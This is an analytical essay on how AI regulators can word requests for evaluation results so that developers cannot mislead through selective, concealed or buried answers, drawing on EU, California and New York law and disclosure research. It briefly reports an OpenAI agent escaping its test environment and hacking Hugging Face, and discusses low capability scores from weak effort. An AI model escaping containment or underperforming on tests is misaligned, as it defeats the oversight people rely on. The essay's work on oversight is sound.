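The case is still an imperfect precedent for selective framing. The Commission called Facebook's information "incorrect or misleading" and contradicted what Facebook had said about the technology, so it did not have to decide whether a company can be fined for an answer in which every sentence is true.

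### Does the AI Act cover failures during testing?

The rule on misleading answers helps the Commission only if it has the authority to ask the question. The incidents it is asking OpenAI and Anthropic about happened during tests. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and therefore doesn't cover testing.

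The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model gives this argument some support. Article 3(63), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could therefore say that a model it was still testing did not yet meet the definition, and that the duties attached to general-purpose models did not yet apply.

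Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read another exemption, in Article 2(6), as covering only systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research. They point out that the Act can apply to systems a company puts into service for its "own use", and that under the accompanying code of practice developers report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But they are mainly concerned with models that do a company's everyday work, such as writing its software, and a model that breaks out of a test is harder to classify.

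Much may depend on whether the model was already on the market when the test took place, since the exclusion in Article 3(63) ends once it is. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risks of what they release, and a break-in during testing is evidence of those risks. Whatever the date of the test, the Commission could therefore argue that it needs the results to judge whether the developer assessed the released model properly, even if the Act does not regulate the test itself. No court has ruled on any of this.

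Until one does, the dispute gives developers another way to frame an answer. A developer that accepts the lawyers' view could write that "no model covered by the Act has been involved in a serious incident" and leave out everything that happened before release. An official who reads the Act more broadly would conclude that nothing had happened. If the developer instead refused to answer because it considered testing exempt, the official would at least know that the developer read the Act differently, and could dispute that reading.

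### What California and New York forbid

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban also covers statements about how a developer carries out its published safety framework, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances." The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators added this exemption late and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

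New York's RAISE Act originally said that developers must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents the law required, according to the National Law Review. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) summarises the new ban as covering materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and doesn't mention omissions or "knowingly". If the final text matches this summary, New York will no longer have to prove that a developer knew its statement was misleading, but it will be able to punish an omission only if the omission made a statement misleading. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and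 White, 2026), so New York cannot have enforced it yet.

The word "catastrophic" narrows California's ban. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A misleading claim about a safeguard against biological weapons could therefore break the law, but the same claim about a safeguard against ordinary fraud probably would not.

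California will also have trouble detecting misleading statements. Developers send the state confidential summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no provision for independent checks. The state may have to rely on insiders to report misleading statements. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who report that a large developer has misled the public about its safety framework.

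### The four answers under each law

The next table applies these rules to the invented developer whose safeguard held in 30 runs and failed in 20. It assumes that the people who wrote the reply knew about all 50 runs, that the safeguard addresses a catastrophic risk, and that the developer gave the same answer to the audience each law protects. The entries are interpretations, since no court has decided a case like this.

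| Law | Falsehood ("held in every run") | Concealment (six results, four missing) | Selection (the ten best) | Emphasis (failures in Annex F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bans on false statements only | Illegal | Legal, unless "unable" is untrue | Probably legal | Legal |
| US offence of concealing facts from an agency | Illegal as a false statement | Probably legal, because the reply admits the gap | Legal, unless a specific rule required the other 40 | Legal |
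| US half-truth rule for investors | Illegal | Risky | Risky | Probably legal |
| EU AI Act | Illegal as "incorrect" | Illegal as "incomplete" | Probably illegal as "misleading" | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | Illegal | Risky | Risky | Probably legal |

The weak point of the second answer is the sentence "We are unable to supply the other four." The developer has 44 more results, so "unable" is untrue unless something prevents it from sending them. A careful lawyer would write "We are not supplying the other four," which is safer under American law and more useful to the regulator.

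The laws differ most on the third answer. In the United States, the developer's best defence is the phrase "as requested", because the agency asked for ten results and got ten. In the EU, the developer could use that phrase to rebut a charge of incompleteness, but not a charge that ten successes in ten runs give a false picture of a safeguard that failed 40% of the time. If the failures came from an early version that engineers had since repaired, the developer would have a reasonable defence under either system.

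The fourth answer is hard to punish anywhere, because the regulator received every result. The European Commission's procedural rules require a company to present its case "in a clear, well-structured and intelligible manner", but only when it responds to preliminary findings. The Article on requests for information has no such wording, so a developer can bury its failures in an annex while officials are still trying to find out what happened.

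### Why the penalties may not deter

A regulator can punish a selected answer only if it learns about the results the developer left out. The Commission found out what was wrong with Facebook's answer because WhatsApp announced the new feature to its users, but a developer never has to announce a failed evaluation run. The Commission has five years from the date of the answer to impose a fine, and each new request or other step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. An insider could leave the company and talk in that time, but not every failure will become known.

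Under Section 1001, a prosecutor must also prove that someone acted knowingly and willfully, which is difficult if one team ran the tests and another wrote the reply. Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that he had misled regulators "unknowingly", and a jury acquitted him. The EU's negligence standard is more practical, because a company can be at fault for failing to ask its own engineers. It also gives lawyers a reason to find out about the 40 other runs before they sign a reply.

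American laws often also require that the missing fact be material. Developers can dispute the materiality of a test result more easily than that of a sum of money, because a failed run may reflect a fault in the test, an outdated model or an attack nobody would attempt. The regulator would need its own engineers to reply, and the company would hold most of the relevant records. The Facebook case suggests that the Commission can avoid much of this argument, because it had to show only that the information was relevant to its assessment, not that it would have changed the decision.

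Even a penalty that is sure to be imposed can be too small. Facebook's fine was worth about $122 million, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU fines Facebook €110m for misleading WhatsApp info*. The legal maximum was 1% of turnover, or nearly $280 million on the figures in Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*. The fine was less than 1% of the €17 billion Facebook paid for WhatsApp, but this comparison exaggerates what Facebook gained by misleading the Commission, which would have approved the purchase anyway. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Mission impossible?* lists much smaller earlier fines for misleading or careless merger filings, including €35,000 for Deutsche BP in 2002 and €90,000 for Tetra Laval in 2004.

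A fine also has to make up for the misleading answers that nobody discovers. Suppose an honest reply would delay a model's release and cost the developer €50 million, and the developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught misleading the regulator. A fine of €50 million would then cost it only €5 million on average. To deter the developer, the fine would have to be €500 million, which the AI Act allows only if the company's annual turnover is at least €16.7 billion. California's $1 million fine would not be enough even if the state caught every offender. Boeing's criminal fine equalled what the company had saved on simulator training, so on its own a fine set that way would deter only a company that was sure of being caught.

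Larger fines may also make developers say less. In a debate in the comments under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that punishing misleading statements does more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to make detailed statements. The same condition applies to a regulator's questions. If developers can answer in generalities, a heavy penalty for misleading details will encourage them to leave the details out.

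For a large developer, losing a favourable decision may be worse than paying the fine. The European Commission can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A company that ends an investigation with a true but misleading answer could therefore face the same investigation several years later, with that answer as evidence.

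## Which questions leave the least room for selection?

A regulator that asks for ten results lets the developer choose which ten to send. If the regulator first asks how many runs there were and then picks the ten itself, a developer that wants to hide its failures has to refuse or lie. Regulators can often change a question like this, so that a selective answer is either visibly selective or false. Developers can get round any single technique, so a good request combines several.

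### How much choice should the developer have?

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked whether someone who can prove only some of what they know should be free to choose which facts to show. They found that rules limiting that choice make disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions in some circumstances.

In the simplest version of the problem, the informed party shows one result with two possible outcomes. This fits a safeguard that either holds or fails. Suppose a good safeguard holds in 60% of runs and a weak one in 30%. The regulator thinks the safeguard is equally likely to be good or weak, and the developer may show one run.

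| Runs the developer can choose from | Good safeguard has a success to show | Weak safeguard has a success to show | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 0.28 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 0.12 |

As with the letter grades, a little choice helps but a lot does harm. The best limit depends on how often a weak safeguard holds, which the regulator may not know. Allowing too few runs does less harm than allowing too many. Allowing one run instead of two lowers informativeness from 0.35 to 0.30, while allowing ten lowers it to 0.12. A regulator that is unsure should therefore allow less choice.

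The gap is larger in the example with grades from A to D. One grade that the developer picks from 50 has an informativeness of 0.05. If the regulator instead draws one of the 50 at random, informativeness rises to 0.48, and with three random draws it rises to 0.70. The single random grade requires no more testing or paperwork from the developer than the chosen one.

One exception is that the developer's best three grades out of ten have an informativeness of 0.85, which is higher than that of three random grades. This is hard to use in practice because the regulator must know that there were ten runs. A regulator that is sure of that can ask for all ten grades, which raises informativeness above 0.9.

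Farina and colleagues discuss two other ways to reduce selection. A regulator can name the facts it wants, as a recruiter does by asking about particular parts of a candidate's experience. This leaves the developer less to choose from, but the regulator may learn little from the facts it names. The regulator can also ask for more evidence, but in Farina and colleagues' experiment, senders with 50 balls to choose from revealed hardly more when they could show three than when they could show one.

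A random draw has weaknesses too. Ten runs drawn from the invented developer's 50 would include about four failures on average. But if the developer added 150 runs of an easy attack that the safeguard always stops, only 20 of the 200 runs would be failures, and about a third of ten-run draws would contain none. The regulator can prevent this by drawing runs separately from each kind of attack. A small draw is also likely to miss a single important result, since a draw of ten runs from 50 has only a one-in-five chance of including any particular run.

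### Asking for the list before the explanation

The regulator needs a list before it can sample at random. Its first letter should therefore ask for an inventory of the developer's models, evaluation runs and incidents, with counts, dates and settings, and leave explanations for later. The developer then has to commit to its counts before it knows which results the regulator will pursue.

An inventory also helps officials meet the AI Act's rule that a request must specify the information wanted, because they can ask for a listed test by date and number.

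A list of incidents should include a description of the records searched. Anthropic's count reportedly rose from three to four when the company widened its search. A regulator told only "three" could easily take that number as final, but with a description of the records searched, it would have seen that the number could rise.

A developer can most easily evade an inventory by defining its entries narrowly. Engineers might call a failed run "debugging", or leave out one they stopped halfway. The regulator should therefore write the definition itself, for example "any recorded attempt to get past the safeguard, including attempts you stopped or later rejected". It should also ask which runs share a model version and a set of prompts. Otherwise a developer could list ten repeats of one successful test as ten successes.

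### Models that never leave the company

Models that only a company's own staff use are the hardest to list. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. An internal model produces none of this information, so the regulator learns of it only if someone inside the company discloses it.

Even an honest developer may struggle to say how many internal models it has. Customers want a released model to be stable, but staff can retrain an internal one every week, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Kwon and Casper describe how one model can split into several variants that do different jobs and then change separately. A model can also pass gradually from experiment to everyday use, without a launch date to report.

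The laws that Kwon and Casper compare don't close this gap. California and New York both require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Both also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. New York will register developers, but not the models they run. Regulators can often demand more information, but they first have to know what to request and from whom, as Kwon and Casper observe.

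One proposal is to define internal models either by what they do, such as work the company relies on, or by a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computing power used. The first definition covers the right models but leaves the developer to judge which ones qualify. The second is easier to check but may include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A request can use both, by asking for every version that could run code on the company's systems or that used more than a stated amount of computing power. It should count variants of one model together, or a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting the computing among them.

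### Choosing the number in advance

A developer that lists every run can still choose how to summarise the results. Suppose each of the invented developer's 50 runs consisted of 40 attempts to get past the safeguard, and in each of the 20 failed runs one attempt succeeded. The developer could correctly report either that the safeguard failed in 40% of runs or that it blocked 99% of attempts. If it also rejected ten of the failed runs as invalid, it could say that the safeguard held in 75% of valid runs.

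The regulator can remove this choice by specifying in its question what to count, what to divide it by, and what to compare it with. For example, it might ask for the number of runs in which at least one attempt succeeded, out of all runs on the list, with rejected runs shown separately. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration vary widely, which shows how much these specifications can matter.

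*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities and collects examples of comparisons that are hard to interpret. Some companies have written that a model scored "above human average" without saying which humans. Others have compared a new model with outdated scores from competitors. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed a published test, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that the new score and older ones came from different tests. A regulator should therefore ask for comparisons that use the same questions and settings. Like the SEC's equal-prominence rule, this works only if someone has defined the standard measure.

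A fixed number also leaves out information. Farina and colleagues mention nutrition labels and bond ratings, which reduce a lot of data to a few figures. Developers who know which figure counts can also improve it without improving much else, for example by training the safeguard against the exact attacks in the test. The regulator can keep the measure the same from year to year but change some of the attacks, and tell developers about the new ones only after they have finished the safeguard.

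### The worst result and the missing result

If a regulator asks for a typical result, the developer decides what is typical, but a request for the worst result has only one correct answer. The FAA, for example, could have asked for the slowest pilot reaction time. A request should ask for both the typical and the worst result, because the worst may be a fluke.

A regulator also has to consider the worst result alongside the number of runs. If a safeguard has a 2% chance of failing badly in each run, a developer that makes ten runs has an 18% chance of seeing at least one bad failure, and one that makes 100 runs has an 87% chance. A regulator that ignored the number of runs would penalize the developer that tested more.

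In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score favours the developer, who can get one by not trying very hard. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or a weak attempt to draw out what it can do. Companies also sometimes publish only results from models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it will be if someone gets around the safeguards. For such tests, the regulator should ask for the highest score anyone obtained, with the best tools available and the safeguards off.

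A developer can leave out its worst result by deciding that the run was faulty, and sometimes it will be right. Regulators should therefore ask for the worst result before any exclusions and, if it was excluded, the reason and the date of that decision. The date matters because an exclusion is easier to believe if engineers made it before they saw the outcome.

Some results are missing because nobody ran the test, and the regulator needs developers to say so in writing. It can send them a list of attacks and require one of three answers for each: "tested", "not tested" or "tested, result withheld". It should treat a blank as a refusal to answer.

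A careful lawyer could still write "not tested" if the company had tried the same attack with slightly different software. The regulator can prevent this by defining the test by its purpose, for example as "this or any other test of whether a user can obtain instructions for making a toxin".

### Fixing the plan before there are results

These methods all apply to results that already exist. A regulator can also ask a developer to say which test will count before running it, as medical researchers do when they register a trial and its main outcome in a public database.

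*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

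Twelve of the 25 later, registered trials had a significant positive result on some measure related to heart disease that was not their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000.

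Psychologists have gone further with the registered report. A journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the article whatever the result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can then make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. Scheel and co-authors (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure about.

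Filing a plan alone seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies with a registered plan to 193 similar studies without one, leaving out registered reports. The average share of positive results was 69% with a plan and 68% without. The registered studies did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

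Evidence from medicine is divided as well. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, though only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which covers new cancer drugs, found that registered trials favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones. One explanation it offers is that researchers may have registered the trials they expected to go well.

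The strongest results come from registered reports, where someone reads the plan, locks it, and must approve any changes. An AI regulator that only collected plans might gain little. It would need to check that each plan names the model version, the attacks, the settings, the number of runs, the measure of success and the rule for stopping, and later compare the results with the plan.

A developer could run the tests privately and then register a plan it knows will succeed. This is a bigger risk in AI than in medicine, because a test costs a developer far less than a trial costs a hospital. The regulator can reduce the risk by adding a few attacks of its own after the developer submits the plan. It can also require the plan before the developer finishes training the model. Registering plans doesn't help with incidents, because incidents are unplanned.

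### What existing templates ask for

Developers in the EU already have two templates, both from the code of practice that they can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first, the *Model Documentation Form*, is meant for every developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Office receives its part of the form only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The form is a poor inventory of a developer's models because one of its first fields, as reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, is for the names of a model's publicly available versions, which leaves out those that only staff use.

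The second template, the Model Report, covers the most advanced models and leaves much less room for selection. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out its contents. Developers that sign the code must give the AI Office "all results" of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe how they ran and scored each evaluation. They must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's full abilities are drawn out. They can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. When they update the report, they must include a list of changes, which makes quiet rewording harder.

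But the developer decides which evaluations are relevant, and the list of contents doesn't include the number of runs. The developer also draws the random samples itself. It must provide at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but five are too few to reliably find an uncommon fault. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, five random samples will contain none in 77% of cases. The code lets the AI Office ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples, and officials should do so routinely, because with 60 the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer rises to 95%.

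STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, goes into more detail about individual tests. Its checklist of 28 questions, some of them alternatives, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three companies' reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

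| Device | EU Model Report | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of tests | All "relevant" results | No, covers only the tests a developer reports |
| Number of runs | Not listed | Yes, for each reported test |
| Internal models | Versions in use, but only once the developer puts a model on the market | Exact version tested |
| Samples | Five random samples per test, more on request | One example question and answer |
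| Worst case | Comparison with the model's full abilities | Representative figures, such as the mean and maximum |
| Missing tests | Reasons for using no outside evaluator | Reasons for having no human comparison |
| Advance plan | Not listed | Whether the developer registered in advance what would disprove its conclusions |

The two templates complement each other. STREAM makes it hard to present a single test selectively, because the reader learns how many runs there were, which safeguards were active and how much the results varied. It also includes a question about notable disagreements over what the results mean. A company's lawyers would probably remove any mention of these if nobody had asked. But a developer could answer every question on the checklist for its ten most flattering tests and omit the rest. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard is meant for judging the quality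 of the reporting, not of the tests. The EU's demand for all relevant results covers more tests, but gives the reader less help in judging each one.

### One question, rewritten

The regulator in the invented case wrote: "Does the safeguard work? Please supply the results of ten evaluation runs." A better request would start by defining a run as any recorded attempt, or series of attempts, to get past the safeguard, including those the developer stopped or rejected. It would also say that the safeguard fails in a run if any attempt obtains a prohibited answer. The first three items requested would be due before the rest. The developer would have to write each answer directly below the question and put any explanation after the figures, in no more than two pages.

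| | Request | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every version of the model that has run since 1 January, including versions that only your staff use. Say which had the safeguard. | Selection: leaving out the versions that did worst |
| 2 | List every run since 1 January, with its date, model version, safeguard version, settings and outcome. State the total. | Selection: choosing ten good runs from 50 |
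| 3 | List every known case outside a test in which someone got past the safeguard. Say which records you searched. | Selection: a low count that results from a narrow search |
| 4 | For each safeguard version and setting, state the number of runs and the number of failures. List rejected runs separately, with reasons and the dates you rejected them. | Emphasis: a favourable denominator, or words such as "a clear majority" |
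| 5 | Give the same figures with the safeguard off, and for the safeguard it replaced, against the same attacks. | Emphasis: a flattering comparison |
| 6 | Describe the most serious failure and what the attacker obtained. State the most time and computing power you gave any attacker. | Selection: a typical result that hides a severe one, or tests with weak attackers |
| 7 | For each attack in our annex, write "tested", "not tested" or "tested, result withheld". Count any test with the same purpose. | Concealment: passing off a bad result as a missing one |
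| 8 | State what has changed in the model, the safeguard or the tests since you last wrote to us. Correct anything that is no longer true. | Selection: leaving an outdated answer in place |
| 9 | Send the complete logs of the runs that we will draw at random from your answer to item 2. | Selection of logs, and false entries in the list |
| 10 | Before your next round of tests, send us the plan for our approval. Afterwards, report every departure from it. | Selection: choosing the measure after seeing the results |

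The invented developer would now have to report all 50 runs in item 2 and account for the 20 failures in item 4. This need not hurt the developer. Suppose the first version of the safeguard failed in 18 of 20 runs, and the repaired version failed in two of 30. The answer to item 4 would be better evidence of improvement than ten clean logs, because the regulator would see the failures that the repair had fixed. If the failures had instead come from the attackers with the most time, the regulator would learn that from item 4 too.

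Because item 2 asks for "every" run, a developer that lists only its ten best runs and gives ten as the total has given a false answer, so even the American laws that don't cover misleading statements apply. The developer could still omit runs and hope that nobody audits the list.

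## How can a regulator check that an answer is complete?

A regulator that asks for every run still has to check that the list is complete. Farina and colleagues point out that penalties for faked evidence only work if someone can check the evidence, which takes resources. The AI Office has two or three officials per company, so it can verify only a small part of what it receives. It can make up for this by choosing carefully what to check, getting information from people other than the developer, and testing models itself.

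### Checking one claim out of several

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who makes claims on several points and a listener who can verify only one of them. The speaker wants approval whatever the truth is and faces no penalty for lying. The listener announces in advance how it will choose what to check and when to approve, and tries to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

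One of their examples can be applied to a safeguard that may or may not stop each of three kinds of attack. The regulator wants to approve the safeguard if it stops at least two, but has time to test it against only one. All eight combinations of outcomes are equally likely.

| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The developer demonstrates any one attack that the safeguard stops | 37.5% |
| The regulator tests one attack at random | 25% |
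| The developer names two attacks that the safeguard stops, and the regulator tests one of them at random | 18.75% |

Under the last rule, a safeguard that stops two or three attacks always passes, because its developer can name two truthfully. If the safeguard stops only one, the developer has to include a false claim, and the regulator tests that claim half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better here. The random test works best when the developer has to commit to its claims before the regulator picks one to test.

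But a regulator can sometimes do better by letting the developer choose which result to show than by checking one at random. Suppose a model has scores from 0 to 100 on two tests, every combination is equally likely, and the regulator wants an average of at least 50. If the developer states both scores and the regulator checks one at random, a developer whose model averages below 50 can inflate one score and go undetected half the time, so the regulator is wrong in a quarter of cases. If the regulator instead lets the developer choose which test to show and requires a score of at least 67 on it, the regulator is wrong in only a sixth of cases. Those errors include rejecting a model with two scores of 60 and approving one with scores of 70 and 10.

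For some claims, a single check is useless. Suppose a developer says that two of its records agree, and each record is equally likely to show any of three or more values. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who looks at only one record does no better than someone who rejects the claim without looking at either. An official who wants to know whether the security team's incident count matches the engineers' count has to read both.

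Spot checks are more useful to a regulator that can fine liars than to the listener in this model. If a developer lists 50 runs and reports 20 failures among them as successes, an official who reads the logs of five randomly chosen runs has a 93% chance of finding at least one false entry.

But if the developer leaves the 20 failures off the list, every log the official reads will be in order. To find omissions, the official has to start from a record that the developer made for another purpose, such as its log of computing jobs or its record of payments to people hired to attack the safeguard. The official can draw five jobs at random from that log and ask where each one appears on the list. If 20 of 50 jobs are missing from the list, the chance of drawing at least one of them is again 93%.

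### Who should choose what to verify?

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested Glazer and Rubinstein's ideas on 540 students. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. In one version, the receiver earned a point for accepting a pair that added up to at least 11 or rejecting one with a lower total. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted.

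Receivers decided correctly 52% of the time when they saw neither card, 78% when they chose one card to see, and 77% when the sender chose it for them. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. When the target was 9 instead of 11, the figures were 64%, 87% and 83%, and the experimenters again found no significant advantage for receivers who chose the card themselves.

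Senders who claimed a good pair almost always showed their higher card. When receivers chose which card to check, they checked the lower claim about a third of the time. They caught a false claim in 30% of cases, compared with less than 4% when senders chose the card. But receivers were too trusting when the claim they checked was true, and often accepted a pair after verifying a low card, although such a pair was good only about half the time. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had checked the higher claim and accepted only when it was true and the card was at least 7.

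An official who finds that ten logs match the developer's list likewise learns that those ten entries are accurate, but still has to ask whether the results are good enough. The experiment is weaker evidence that developers should choose which logs to send, because both players knew there were exactly two cards, which left the sender little to select from. Burdea and colleagues caution that letting the sender choose may hurt the receiver more when the evidence is more complex.

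### Informants who want a different answer

A regulator doesn't have to work out what a developer left out if someone else can prove the missing facts and wants to reveal them, for example because the false impression harms them. Suppose the developer sends logs of ten successful runs, and a rival harmed by the omission happens to have the logs of 20 failed ones. The rival will send them, so even an official who takes every document at face value will see both the successes and the failures.

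The economists Lipman and Seppi (1995) modelled this kind of competition between informants when the reader can verify only part of their information. Burdea and colleagues suggest that such competition helps the reader get reliable information. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) builds on earlier disclosure games, including one by Milgrom and Roberts (1986), and adds the assumption that informants have to spend money to find evidence.

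In their numerical example, an arbitrator who heard nothing would be right half the time, and one who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. When two opposed parties each search for evidence and show only what helps their own side, the arbitrator is right 77% of the time. Most of the shortfall from 85% arises because one party sometimes hides unfavourable evidence that the other fails to find.

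An AI developer's potential opponents seldom have its failed logs, and most of them share some of its interests.

| Informant | What it may be able to prove | Where its interests coincide with the developer's |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Failures it finds by testing the public model | Neither wants demands that both would have to meet |
| Outside evaluator | Results it obtained with the developer's permission | It needs permission again next time, as METR does |
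| Cloud provider | How much computing power the developer used, and when | The developer is a large customer, and the provider may have invested in it |
| Employee reporting in confidence | Failed runs, internal models and messages | The employee's pay, shares and career depend on the company |
| Organisation whose systems a model entered | Its own record of the break-in | It may not want to publicise its weak security |

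Rivals are more useful for exposing one developer's failures than for exposing practices that all developers share. A rival may readily report that a competitor's safeguard fails, but it is unlikely to suggest that the AI Office ask every developer for its failed runs. If all developers use the same generous definition of a successful run, none of them has a reason to mention it.

Employees are the only informants in the table who are likely to know about an abandoned run. They can report it through the Commission's whistleblower tool, but a tip can be hard to act on, because asking the developer about it may reveal who sent it. An official who hears about a run that failed on 3 May could instead ask for a list of every run in May, or send the same question to several developers. If the run is missing from the developer's reply, the official knows that the reply is incomplete. Because the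 developer can't tell what its staff have reported, it risks being caught whenever it omits an item.

### Auditors the developer doesn't choose

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there with high pollution potential must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

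The study covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers picked at random for a new system that lasted two years. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
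- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeated readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

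The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

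Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

The trial dealt with false numbers, whereas an AI developer's auditor might report only true ones and still overlook the failed runs. The changes to how auditors are appointed and paid should help here too, because an auditor who needs the client's goodwill has the same reason to ignore unfavourable records as to invent favourable numbers. But random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models.

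Repeat visits like those in Gujarat would have to change for AI. The engineers there knew which chimney to measure, but repeating an AI test the developer listed doesn't reveal tests it left out. The second auditor should instead search the developer's records without seeing what the first one found. The regulator can then use the overlap to estimate how much both missed, as biologists do when they count animals. Suppose one auditor finds 12 incidents and the other finds ten, six of which the first also found. The second auditor found half of the first one's incidents, so a reasonable guess is that it found half of all incidents, which makes 20. Together they found 16, so about four are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to find, for example because the company's monitoring recorded very little about them.

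### Questioning the people who know

Exchanging letters, as SEC staff do with companies, helps mainly with gaps that officials can see. In an interview, an official can ask an engineer what the company tried and abandoned, and get an answer that no lawyer has edited.

Hard questioning can also mislead the decision-maker. Fluet and Lanzi added cross-examination to their model by letting each party's lawyer ask the other side whether it had withheld evidence. This questioning was imperfect, so an honest witness sometimes appeared to be hiding something. The model also included redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer then asks questions to repair the damage.

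| Procedure | Honest party fails questioning | Party hiding evidence fails | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone made decisions worse, even though it exposed most of the parties that were hiding evidence. The opposing lawyer wants the witness to fail as often as possible, so the lawyer chooses questions just reliable enough for a failure to persuade the arbitrator. After a failure, the arbitrator is almost exactly undecided, so ruling against the witness is wrong about as often as ruling for the witness. Cross-examination therefore shifts mistakes from one side to the other without making them rarer.

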